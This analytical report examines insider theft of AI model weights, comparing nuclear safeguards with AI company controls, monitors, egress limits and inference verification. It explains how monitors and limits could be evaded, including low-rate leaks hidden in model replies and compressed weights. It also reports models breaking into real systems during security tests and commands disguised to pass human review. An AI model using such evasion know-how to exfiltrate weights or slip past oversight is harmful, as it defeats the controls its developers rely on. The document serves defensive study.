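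Both leaks show how quickly weights can spread once somebody publishes them. They are weaker evidence about how well a company can guard a model it has not shared, because Meta and Mistral had already sent these weights to other organisations.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | Status | What left, or may have left | How it came to light | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, appealing | Documents on chips and software | Tip from outside | 19 months |
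| Li, xAI | Civil claim | Confidential files | Review of security logs, according to xAI | 17 days |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged, presumed innocent | Recorded speech, contents not public | Security sweep | About 2 days |
| LLaMA, Meta | Leak | Weights | Public posting | At most a week |
| "miqu", Mistral | Leak | Compressed weights | Public posting | Unknown |

Ding was discovered in a similar way to the nuclear thieves who tried to find customers. Authorities noticed the group that stole submarine fuel from Sevmorput because its members asked around for a buyer, and Google learned about Ding because he had advertised his experience in a public presentation. If he had quietly handed the files to a single customer, there would have been no presentation to report. The logs would still have shown the uploads, but investigators would have needed another reason to check them.

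The cases at xAI and OpenAI are more encouraging, since each company says its own security work uncovered the problem. The closest nuclear equivalents are Wilmington and Ignalina, where staff could see that a can or a fuel assembly was missing. xAI relied on a record of the copying, because no file was missing. OpenAI's security staff found a device that should not have been there, which is easier than detecting a copied file because the device was still in the room.

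The police caught Smirnov partly by luck, because he happened to be standing with suspected battery thieves. None of the AI cases seems to have depended on such luck, but as far as the published accounts show, none began with a warning from a colleague either. Ding's intern had his badge and knew he was not in the office, but she testified that he had not told her he was raising money for a start-up in China. Someone in her position might report a request to use a colleague's badge if managers treated badge-sharing as a security matter rather than a way round the attendance rules. The managers would also have to act on the report, which Veerman's employer failed to do when he warned it about Khan.

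### Why few known cases do not mean few thefts

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by an employee of the company that developed it, but that does not establish that such thefts are rare. If each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of five thefts became public (0.8⁵ = 0.33). It would take 14 thefts to bring that chance below 5 percent. The real figure is unknown and could be lower for weights than for uranium, because copying weights leaves nothing missing from the inventory.

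The known cases, like the nuclear ones, also overrepresent thieves who attract attention. Meta and Mistral found out about their leaks because somebody published the files. An intelligence service with the same files would have kept them secret. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since a public case can worry investors and reveal security weaknesses. Google referred Ding to the FBI, but another company might dismiss an employee after a similar discovery and never mention it.

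Theft of weights might also actually be uncommon. Far fewer employees need to copy weights than need to read technical documents, and someone changing jobs may find it easier to use stolen know-how than a rival's entire model, which the new employer might recognise. A thief also needs enough chips to run the model. These points make frequent theft by people changing jobs less likely, but they apply less to an employee working for a government that already has the chips and does not plan to sell anything.

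## What AI companies do to protect weights, and what reviewers found

RAND's 2024 study on protecting model weights set out five security levels, which reviewers and journalists now use to rate AI companies. Anthropic has published a list of ten controls and said which potential thieves it does not expect them to stop, including the employees with the best opportunity to steal a model.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

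RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. Only two were experts on insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal weights, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for different attackers. Five involve exploiting people, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting a spy hired. Insiders can also use many of the others, such as finding a less secure copy of the weights or leaving a device in the building.

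The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. They disagreed much more about the feasibility of attacks through people than about the feasibility of ordinary hacking, so the scores for attacks through people are rough averages of very different opinions.

The security levels correspond to five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

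| Level | Whom the system should probably stop | Some measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, software that makes copying harder, an insider-threat programme |
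| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of output, staged thefts, tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND first includes insiders at SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. This belongs in SL2 because many other controls depend on it. For example, a company can't limit what leaves a server if it doesn't know the server holds a copy. If a copy is forgotten on a poorly protected machine, someone can steal it without having to get past the rest of the company's security.

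At SL3, companies should also reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless this number fell to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. To reduce the conflict, RAND suggests that researchers work with a model through software that runs it and returns results but does not let them read the whole file. Many people could then use the weights every day without being able to copy them.

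RAND puts criminals and insiders at the same level because they cost about the same to defend against, but the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company could be good at keeping out criminals and bad at stopping its own engineers, and its level alone would not show the difference. RAND did not intend the levels as a certificate, and describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

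### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on access to its model weights. They can be grouped by purpose, as a nuclear plant might group its own controls.

| Purpose | Anthropic's controls |
|---|---|
| Control who enters, and with what | Physical security keys for logging in; approved devices only; approved network locations only; hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts; barriers between networks; approved software only on staff devices |
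| Require approval | A second employee must approve requests for access |
| Limit what leaves | Caps on the rate of data transfer; a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's control |
| Keep records | Central logs, with software that looks for anomalies |

Six of the ten measures control entry, and they work mainly against outsiders who have stolen a password or broken into a laptop. They do less to stop an insider, just as better gates would not have stopped Smirnov. An insider has his own security key and an approved laptop, and he works from an approved network. Having to log in again every hour would hardly hinder him. The list of approved software may stop him from running his own copying tool, but he can probably copy a file with ordinary tools.

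The other four controls also apply to insiders. Requiring a second employee's approval is a remote form of the two-person rule, so its value depends largely on how often honest approvers let bad requests through. Anthropic has not published that rate, and it withheld part of its footnote on this control.

The same report describes a similar check at Anthropic. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, usually needs an employee's permission to run a command that the employee has not approved in advance. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thinks this is probably because nearly all the commands are harmless, so people stop being careful. Employees who approve access to weights may see fewer requests and take more care over each, but nearly all of those requests will be legitimate too.

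The caps on transfer rates are meant to make stealing several terabytes slower and easier to detect. Anthropic does not disclose the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time it adds. The block on outside cloud storage closes the route that Ding used at Google. It should work well if it blocks uploads by destination, but less well if it has to recognise the file as weights, because an engineer could disguise the file as Ding disguised his documents.

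Central logs make it harder for one administrator to hide a theft by altering the records on a single machine, but, as in Ding's case, they help only if somebody checks them.

The list does not include counting copies of the weights or searching people for portable drives. Anthropic may do both, since it presents these ten controls only as notable ones. Its online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) contains a longer list, from October 2024, of controls that the company planned or already had. They included sweeps for listening devices, a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, and hired testers to simulate an insider's attack.

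The 2024 list also included fake model weights as bait. Nobody needs to open a fake file for work, so anyone who does has either made a mistake or is looking for something to steal. Normal work should therefore produce almost no alerts, which avoids many of the false alarms raised by software that searches for unusual behaviour. But an engineer who handles the real weights probably knows which files are fake, so bait is better at catching intruders and curious colleagues than at catching people like Smirnov.

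### Fewer standing accounts and a closed network

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company expected its new Mythos model to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its use of AI agents had outgrown its methods for controlling access. By the end of August, it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

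Someone with standing access can reach the weights at any time without asking, so a rule that requires approval for each request does not affect them. Once engineers lose standing access, they must ask each time, which gives the company a record of who asked and a chance to refuse.

Programs also move weights, using automated accounts, for example when a new server starts up. An employee who controls such a program may be able to use its access without requesting his own. The log might then show only that the program copied a file, which it does many times a day.

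In 2024, Anthropic planned to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". Nearly two years later it reported a reduction, but it does not say how many accounts had standing access before or after the change. The NSA also reported that it had reduced its number of privileged users after Snowden, but auditors found that the number had risen. There is no sign that this happened at Anthropic, but an outside auditor would need both counts to check.

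A cap on transfer rates alone still lets a patient insider send data anywhere. Blocking outbound traffic by default limits him to approved destinations, so he must find one he controls or get a new one approved. The block therefore becomes weaker as the list of approved destinations gets longer.

A safeguard also has to be configured correctly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to these incidents, but admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence where it needed several. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 and four at SL4. If two layers each fail one time in ten, both should fail together one time in a hundred, provided they are independent.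 They are not independent if one administrator can change the settings of both.

### What a test would measure

Anthropic's lists do not include the probability that an employee who tried to steal the weights would be caught. An AI company could adopt a detection target like the 95 percent in American nuclear rules and measure its performance by asking trusted employees to try to smuggle out a large dummy file.

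It takes many such tests to prove much. If the security team caught all of 20 staged thefts, it could say with 95 percent confidence only that its detection rate was at least 86 percent. It would have to catch 59 in a row to show a rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence. The employees staging the thefts would also have to try as hard as a real thief and know as much about the controls. RAND recommends both manual and automated attempts of this kind at SL4, a higher level than the one where it first covers insiders.

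Anthropic has published test results for a related control, an AI monitor that checks the work of its coding agents. As of February 2026, for more than 90 percent of employees, the monitor covered at least a tenth of their agents' code edits and commands. It flagged 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks in one test, 98 percent of 46 in another and all 37 in a third. These tests involved misbehaving software rather than human thieves, so the percentages do not measure how well the monitor would catch employees stealing weights.

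The monitor produced roughly 10,000 alerts a week. A second model filtered out common kinds of false positive, and a third summarised the rest. One researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic tested the monitor but not the filter, so the 91 percent is the chance that an attack raises an alert, not the chance that a person learns of it. Google's security staff had a similar problem on a larger scale.

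### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic calls its stricter set of protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two cover different attackers. ASL-3 is supposed to protect models from most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". It is not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten exceptionally capable non-state groups, or sophisticated insiders.

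A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights, regardless of skill, so even a careless engineer who maintains the servers would count. According to the February report, defending against sophisticated insiders requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which suggests a few people working for a foreign government. On 14 May, Anthropic changed a footnote and broadened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It called this a minor revision. About a week later, it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections into effect.

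Critics outside the company thought the change might be large. Anthropic had not said how many employees could request access to systems that process weights, and the critics suspected that much of the technical staff could. They also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the company cannot stop an engineer from stealing the weights, it may also fail to stop a criminal who has taken over that engineer's laptop, and ASL-3 is supposed to stop criminals.

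Because of the timing, some of them suspected that Anthropic could not meet its commitment as originally worded. The company may instead have met it with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or the old wording may have committed it to more than anyone intended. Published sources don't show which explanation is correct.

A second dispute concerned the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their customers, so the weights have to run on machines in their data centres. One critic argued that an executive at a cloud company could order a team to extract the weights. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage, so it ought to protect against cloud staff unless they count as insiders. If they do, the exclusion covers many people who do not work for Anthropic. The critic estimated that it could then apply to 2,000 or 3,000 people, when readers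 of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

Anthropic staff replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms. One of them thought the scenario fell outside the policy's scope and doubted that executives would risk such a theft. He thought the main danger from models at this level was their use by individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that the protections should be judged against that threat. He also doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

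His last point exposed a problem with the definition of "sophisticated insider". He had taken the term to mean someone authorised to access the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. The second group is probably much larger, since a technician can work on a server without permission to open the files on it. Getting the weights off a well-designed cloud server without permission may be very hard, even for someone standing next to it. But the February 2026 report kept the broader wording, and the number of people in the excluded group has not been published.

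Smirnov would have been a sophisticated insider by this definition, and so would Antonov, the guard at Andreeva Guba. By contrast, American nuclear rules on false records cover employees in every position. Most known thieves of nuclear material had access to it, so a nuclear standard that excluded everyone with access would exclude most of them.

Anthropic still applies controls to the employees covered by the exclusion. They need a colleague's approval for access, and the transfer caps and logs apply to them too, but the company does not claim that these controls would be enough. Stating this gap openly is more useful than vaguely promising to protect the weights from everyone, because outsiders then know which question to ask next.

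### Company plans and industry recommendations

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains the ASL standards. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Under the recommendations, more capable models should get stronger protections. Anthropic's regular risk reports are supposed to explain any gap between these recommendations and its own practice.

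The company stopped promising to provide the highest levels of protection by itself. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This could be honesty about a promise no company could have kept, or a sign that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so becomes expensive. The May 2025 footnote makes the second reading more plausible.

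Version 3.0 also introduced a roadmap of public, non-binding goals. One is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. This would help with logs that nobody has time to read. Like the AI tools for nuclear sites, the AI would have few real thefts to learn from.

Outside reviewers may eventually check some of this. The new policy requires external review of risk reports in certain circumstances, and reviewers are to see the reports with few or no redactions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request such reviews and must approve the reviewers. An unredacted report would let reviewers read the withheld footnote on approvals, though reading it would not test the control it describes.

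OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in September 2023. RAND reviewed frameworks of this type in 2024 and found that they linked a model's risk to the attackers it should be secure against but did not yet contain concrete security plans.

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly, recommending roughly SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement and roughly SL3 for slightly less capable models. This is a broader aim than Anthropic's ASL-3 because SL3 covers insiders. It is also a weaker commitment, since Google DeepMind only recommends these levels and they apply only once a model reaches those abilities.

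The most recent public evidence about OpenAI is a report by Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that the company has recruited from the CIA as foreign spies target AI laboratories. The hires make sense, since RAND recommends experience with intelligence agencies from SL4 upwards. People who have run or caught spies may recognise an attempt to recruit an engineer sooner than a network specialist would, but they cannot make up for an engineer's unrestricted access to the weights.

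### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviews found that neither company had enough protection against sophisticated attacks by China and other states, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Both companies were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to EconoTimes' summary of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

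Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3 (SL3) rather than at or just below it. The difference matters because a company at SL3 should be able to stop insiders, while a company below it might not be able to.

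Most of the coverage was about foreign hackers. Faisal describes SL3 as enough to keep out criminal syndicates and other groups without state backing, and does not mention employees. A company could fall just short of SL3 because it patches software too slowly, or because an engineer could steal a model. The published rating does not show which measures were missing at either company. The rating also depends on how much of the companies' systems the reviewers could examine, since a reviewer who sees only documents can rate only what the documents describe.

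A rating just below SL3 would fit Anthropic's own account of its security. SL3, the third of RAND's security levels, includes protection against insiders, and Anthropic said in February that it could not yet defend against insiders with access to systems that process weights. The changes it made between April and August may have narrowed that gap.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts leading AI companies at broadly SL3. It may draw on some of the same people and documents as the reviews, so the two similar ratings are not much stronger evidence than one. Both ratings are more informative about protection against outsiders than about the chance of catching a particular employee who steals weights.

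### Legal requirements

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote in February that federal action on AI safety had been slow and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. After the December report, experts called for more government oversight and more investment in protecting models, according to Mehta.

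Requiring a company to publish a framework makes its promises easier to check, but this is much weaker than the detection targets and deadlines that nuclear plants must meet. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, and before Apollo the Atomic Energy Commission assumed the same of uranium companies. But an AI company would not bear most of the harm that a theft might cause other people, so it may still spend too little on security.

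### The cost to research speed

Anthropic reported that the burden of implementing ASL-3 was reasonable. The work in 2026 was more disruptive. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work.

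If the 150 engineers each spent two months on this, the total was 25 years of work. At an assumed $1 million per engineer per year, that is $25 million, or about 3 percent of the cost of the most expensive training run by July 2026. The delay to new products probably cost more, because it may have let competitors get ahead, but that loss is harder to estimate.

Much of this took effort only once, but some controls slow people down every day. A researcher who wants to examine the weights in an unusual way may have to wait for a colleague to read and approve the code. On a network that blocks outbound traffic, staff may need approval to use each new outside service. Researchers on an isolated network have no internet access.

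The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures of this kind. Some thought that limiting the rate at which data can leave systems with access to the weights would be very useful and would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought it would be ineffective and do severe harm. Which view is right depends partly on what the system sends out. A chatbot's replies contain far less data than its weights, so a strict limit may hardly affect a server that only answers customers. A research cluster that regularly exchanges large files with other systems needs a much higher limit, which also lets a thief copy the weights out faster.

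RAND expects the compromises to become significantly greater at SL4, and some measures for SL5 could take years. Restricted software for working with the weights looks more worthwhile, because it lets researchers keep using the model while few of them can copy it. Building the software takes engineers' time at first but saves time later, because researchers who never receive the file do not need a colleague's approval to open it.

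## Counting copies, keys and outgoing data

Nuclear accountants measure material in grams. An AI company could instead count the authorised copies of a model, the times a machine unlocks one, and the bytes that leave its network.

### A register of copies

A register lists every authorised copy of the weights, with the machine that holds it, the person or program that made it, and the date. Software searches the company's storage for copies, and staff compare the results with the list. The calculation resembles a material balance:

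Unexplained copies = copies found − copies registered

An accountant of model weights is looking for more copies than the list shows, whereas an apparent gain at a plutonium plant is a sign of error. A shortage of copies probably means that somebody deleted one without updating the list, or that the list was wrong from the start, as it was at Los Alamos.

The software can recognise a copy by its hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a different one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping the hashes of all model files in a ledger, which each server would check when it loads a model. Other systems would keep their own records of the hashes they had seen and periodically check that the ledger still contained them. An administrator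 would have to alter many separate systems to remove an entry unnoticed.

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. A compressed copy has a different hash, so the software must also flag large files that nobody can explain. This is hard because research clusters hold many large files.

Periodic scans can also miss short-lived copies. If an engineer makes a copy on an ordinary server, sends it elsewhere and deletes it after six hours, a daily scan has a 25 percent chance of running while the copy exists, and a weekly scan has less than a 4 percent chance. Recording the creation of every large file would reveal such copies, provided the engineer can't switch the recording off.

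A scan will never find a copy outside the company. If one turns up, a hidden label like Mistral's watermark could help investigators trace it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) put a 128-bit label into one layer of a model, which is enough to record when and on which server someone made the copy. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model some more. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. With a different label in each registered copy, investigators could focus on the people who had access to one server at one time.

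### Keys that never leave the hardware

Encryption lets the company count keys, which is easier than counting copies. Nobody can use an encrypted file without its key, a random number that is typically 256 bits long, so the company can make as many encrypted copies as it needs and concentrate on guarding the key. RAND asks companies to keep all keys in a key management system from SL2 upwards, and to use confidential computing "when available" at SL4.

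In confidential computing, a chip decrypts and processes data in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. For model weights, it could work like this:

1. A program encrypts the weights with a new key before they leave the training cluster.
2. A tamper-resistant device stores the key and never displays it to anyone.
3. When a server needs the model, its chip sends the device a signed statement of the hardware and software it is running.
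4. The device compares the statement with a list of approved configurations, which no employee can change alone.
5. If they match, the device sends the key in a form that only that chip can read, and records the release.
6. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model.

Staff can now compare key releases with server starts. If 400 approved servers started in a day and the device released the key 401 times, somebody has to explain the extra release. This comparison is much more like GE's check of its numbered cans at Wilmington than a search for stray files, because each chip has a serial number and an employee cannot duplicate it. A stolen encrypted copy does little harm as long as the thief has no approved chip to run it on. The company can also retire a model by destroying its key, which makes every encrypted copy useless.

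All this assumes that the chip's protection works even against someone with physical access to the chip. A thief who extracted the secret that a chip uses to sign its statements could make an unapproved machine look approved. Some Nvidia chips can verify that they are running only authorised firmware, but Brown and colleagues note that not every server has such features and that the features may have limitations.

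The approved software must also not write out the weights. An engineer who gets a program that does so onto the approved list doesn't need the key, so changes to that list need at least as much scrutiny as requests for access. Servers that only answer customers can run a few simple programs, but researchers who examine the weights directly need more flexible software, which is harder to check.

Finally, no unencrypted copy can remain from training or in an old backup. Rinberg and colleagues recommend encrypting training checkpoints and backups with hardware-protected keys and logging every restoration of a backup. They would also put different people in charge of training and of serving customers, and change the keys when a model moves between the two.

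The key becomes the most valuable thing to steal. It is only 32 bytes, about 60 billion times smaller than a 2-terabyte model, so a thief could write it on a slip of paper. Someone who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key to use it. A limit on outgoing data would not stop the key from being stolen, so it must stay unreadable to staff and to ordinary software.

### Bytes sent and bytes explained

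The company can also meter the data centre's internet connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave the data centre over that connection, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB that way, whatever method they used.

A 10-gigabit link can carry a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. An egress limit of 1 megabyte a second would lengthen the transfer to about 23 days, but a busy service needs a higher limit. A service that sends customers 4 terabytes of text a day needs an average of 46 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all that capacity would have the model in 12 hours.

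Such a company also needs a balance:

Unexplained data = bytes sent − bytes explained by approved uses

Most of the outgoing data that the company can explain consists of replies to customers. The company knows how many tokens it has charged for, and at roughly four bytes each, a trillion tokens account for 4 terabytes. It adds the overhead of encryption and network protocols, its own logs, and any file transfers that staff have approved. Rinberg and colleagues would also require every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that a server could not start a transfer by itself.

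Suppose 1 percent of the 4 terabytes remains unexplained. That is 40 GB a day, enough to carry the whole model out in 50 days. For the balance to prevent this, the company must act before the transfer ends:

Time to notice + time to stop the transfer < size of the model ÷ unexplained data per day

A monthly review would meet this condition with 20 days to spare, although 60 percent of the model would already have been copied out. On an unrestricted 10-gigabit link, even an hourly review would be too late, so software would have to cut the connection without waiting for a person.

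The size in this formula is the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model about sixteenfold with little loss of accuracy, and their other results suggest that larger models may compress even better. The company may also have smaller models worth protecting, which would take less time to steal.

| What leaves | 10-gigabit link | Limit of 1 megabyte a second | 40 GB a day unexplained |
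|---|---|---|---|
| 2-terabyte model | 27 minutes | 23 days | 50 days |
| 200 GB model | 3 minutes | 2.3 days | 5 days |
| 2-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold | 100 seconds | 1.4 days | 3 days |

For the two smaller files, a monthly review would be far too late.

The accounting has to include every route out. NUMEC never mapped how its uranium was leaving. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), introducing egress limits forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

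### Sending less in the first place

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) argues for strict limits on outgoing data. He estimated that a company's most powerful model would probably send out, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model contains. If the company could reduce that total below the size of the weights, even someone who controlled every server could not send the model out over the network.

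The company can reduce outgoing data by not sending back prompts, which customers already have, and by keeping drafts and intermediate reasoning inside. Researchers can work in a building next to the servers, with its own limit on what leaves.

The company can also compress its replies. Greenblatt proposed keeping a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the restricted connection. Where the weaker model correctly predicts the stronger model's next words, the company needs to send very little data. If this shrank 4 terabytes of replies a day to 400 gigabytes, the limit could fall to under 5 megabytes a second. Copying the full model would then take five days, even if it used the whole limit, leaving no room for replies. Greenblatt was very unsure but thought a hundredfold reduction plausible, which would extend the copying time to 50 days.

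*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests that the most capable models might only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer. Text usually compresses better than weights, so such methods should slow a thief more than they inconvenience customers. They suit a company's best model better than its cheaper ones, which produce far more text relative to their size.

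Greenblatt wrote that he was not a security expert and had spent about four hours on the article. He guessed there was a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defence without guaranteeing this.

### What normal variation can hide

Discrepancies in this balance come from incomplete records rather than imprecise instruments, but the statistics of nuclear accounting still apply and give much better results here. Suppose that the unexplained data at the service in the example normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 GB a day (an invented figure). An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off falsely about once in two years. If a thief took 40 GB a day, the company would have an 84 percent chance of noticing on the first day, when only 2 percent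 of the model was gone.

A more patient thief might take 10 GB a day and need 200 days to copy the whole model. Page's test, with the settings used earlier for plutonium, would detect this after about eight days on average, when the thief had 4 percent of the model. At the plutonium plant, nearly seven significant quantities were gone before the same test raised an alarm. The test catches the weight thief earlier because a full copy of the weights is 200 times the daily sigma, while 8 kg of plutonium is only slightly more than the monthly sigma.

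This advantage disappears if the company accepts some unexplained data, as Luch did with uranium. If it allows 1 percent for overhead but the true overhead is 0.5 percent, an insider can take 20 GB a day without exceeding the allowance and will have the model in 100 days. The company should therefore work out what its overhead consists of and keep reducing the unexplained part. This is easier than measuring the uranium stuck in a pipe, because the company can trace where each connection goes.

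Large swings in traffic are harder to deal with. Brown and colleagues point out that the load on servers running language models varies widely, which could hide a thief's activity. If sigma were 100 GB a day in the example instead of 10, a theft of 40 GB a day would look like noise on any single day. Even after 50 days, when the thief would have the whole model, the total would be only 2.8 sigmas above normal, short of the 3.29 needed for a 95 percent chance of detection.

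### Recomputing a model's replies

A balance measures how much data leaves, not what the data contains. If somebody took over a server and altered its replies to carry other information, those replies would still count as explained. The company can look for such changes by recomputing the replies.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server chooses one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, a second server can repeat the calculation and should choose the same tokens. The design by Rinberg and colleagues logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. Checking a reply takes less server time than generating it, because the trusted server can process all its tokens at once.

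The sample can be small. If a thief has altered 1 percent of replies, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered reply. The thief must not be able to predict which replies the server will check, just as a thief at a nuclear plant must not know which cans inspectors will open.

But honest replies do not always match. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, which occasionally changes the token the model produces. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to one of OpenAI's models 1,000 times, about 5 percent of the points in the resulting texts had more than one continuation. On their own server, with a different model, the figure was 0.2 percent. They therefore score each token by how easily rounding could explain it, instead of treating every mismatch as suspicious.

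The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that replies that passed the check could carry less than 0.5 percent of the information that unchecked replies could. Stealing a 1-terabyte model, which might otherwise take a day, would take more than 200 days. At the service in the example, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take 100 days instead of 12 hours. These times are calculated from an upper limit on what the check would let through, not measured in staged thefts, so a real thief would probably be slower.

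The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 percent of honest tokens, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If errors are independent, a 0.01 percent rate would flag at least one token in about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies, and a 1 percent rate would do so in nearly all of them. Rinberg and colleagues left it to each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm.

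Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed this problem by combining evidence from many replies. Their monitor starts with a score of 1, which rises after a suspicious reply and falls after a clean one. Suppose that 10 percent of honest replies look suspicious. The monitor might multiply its score by 5.5 after a suspicious reply and by 0.5 after a clean one. On honest traffic, the average multiplier is then:

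0.10 × 5.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow unless suspicious replies become more common than they should be. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious, and sets the multipliers according to earlier replies. The chance of even one false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs, whereas Page's test will eventually give a false alarm.

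The guarantee holds only while legitimate traffic resembles the replies used to calibrate the monitor. A software update or a new kind of customer could invalidate the guarantee, much as a change in process would invalidate a nuclear plant's baseline.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 replies per model. No honest sequence set off an alarm.

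| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered replies, server cannot see the seed | All sequences detected, typically after 6 to 14 replies |
| Altered replies, server can see the seed, Qwen3-32B model leaking 0.026 bits per token | All detected, typically after 85 replies |
| Altered replies, server can see the seed, Qwen3-30B-A3B model leaking 0.030 bits per token | None detected within 250 replies |

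They also tested the simplest policy based on the earlier method, an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This policy flagged nearly every honest sequence and missed every theft in which the server could not see the seed.

These results are promising, but the evidence is thin. The simulated sequences for each model reuse the same 250 test prompts, and the models are much smaller than those a company would most want to protect. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both papers, so they are not independent of the industry.

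The leak that the monitor missed would be slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a service sending a trillion tokens a day would need almost a year and a half to leak 2 terabytes, even if every reply carried part of the model. By then, the model would probably be worth much less. But at that rate, about 30 replies could leak a 256-bit key, which is another reason to keep keys where the server's ordinary software cannot read them.

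### Drives, logs and approved transfers

None of the network checks would detect an employee carrying out a drive. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft from their analysis, and Greenblatt also leaves it to guards and searches in the 25 percent estimate. Item accounting works for the data centre's own drives, but not for one that the thief brings in. Greenblatt suggests a building with a single entrance, scans of everyone who leaves, and maintenance teams of five who watch each other. At SL4, RAND would ban personal devices near the equipment that stores the weights. Encryption also helps, because encrypted weights are useless without the key.

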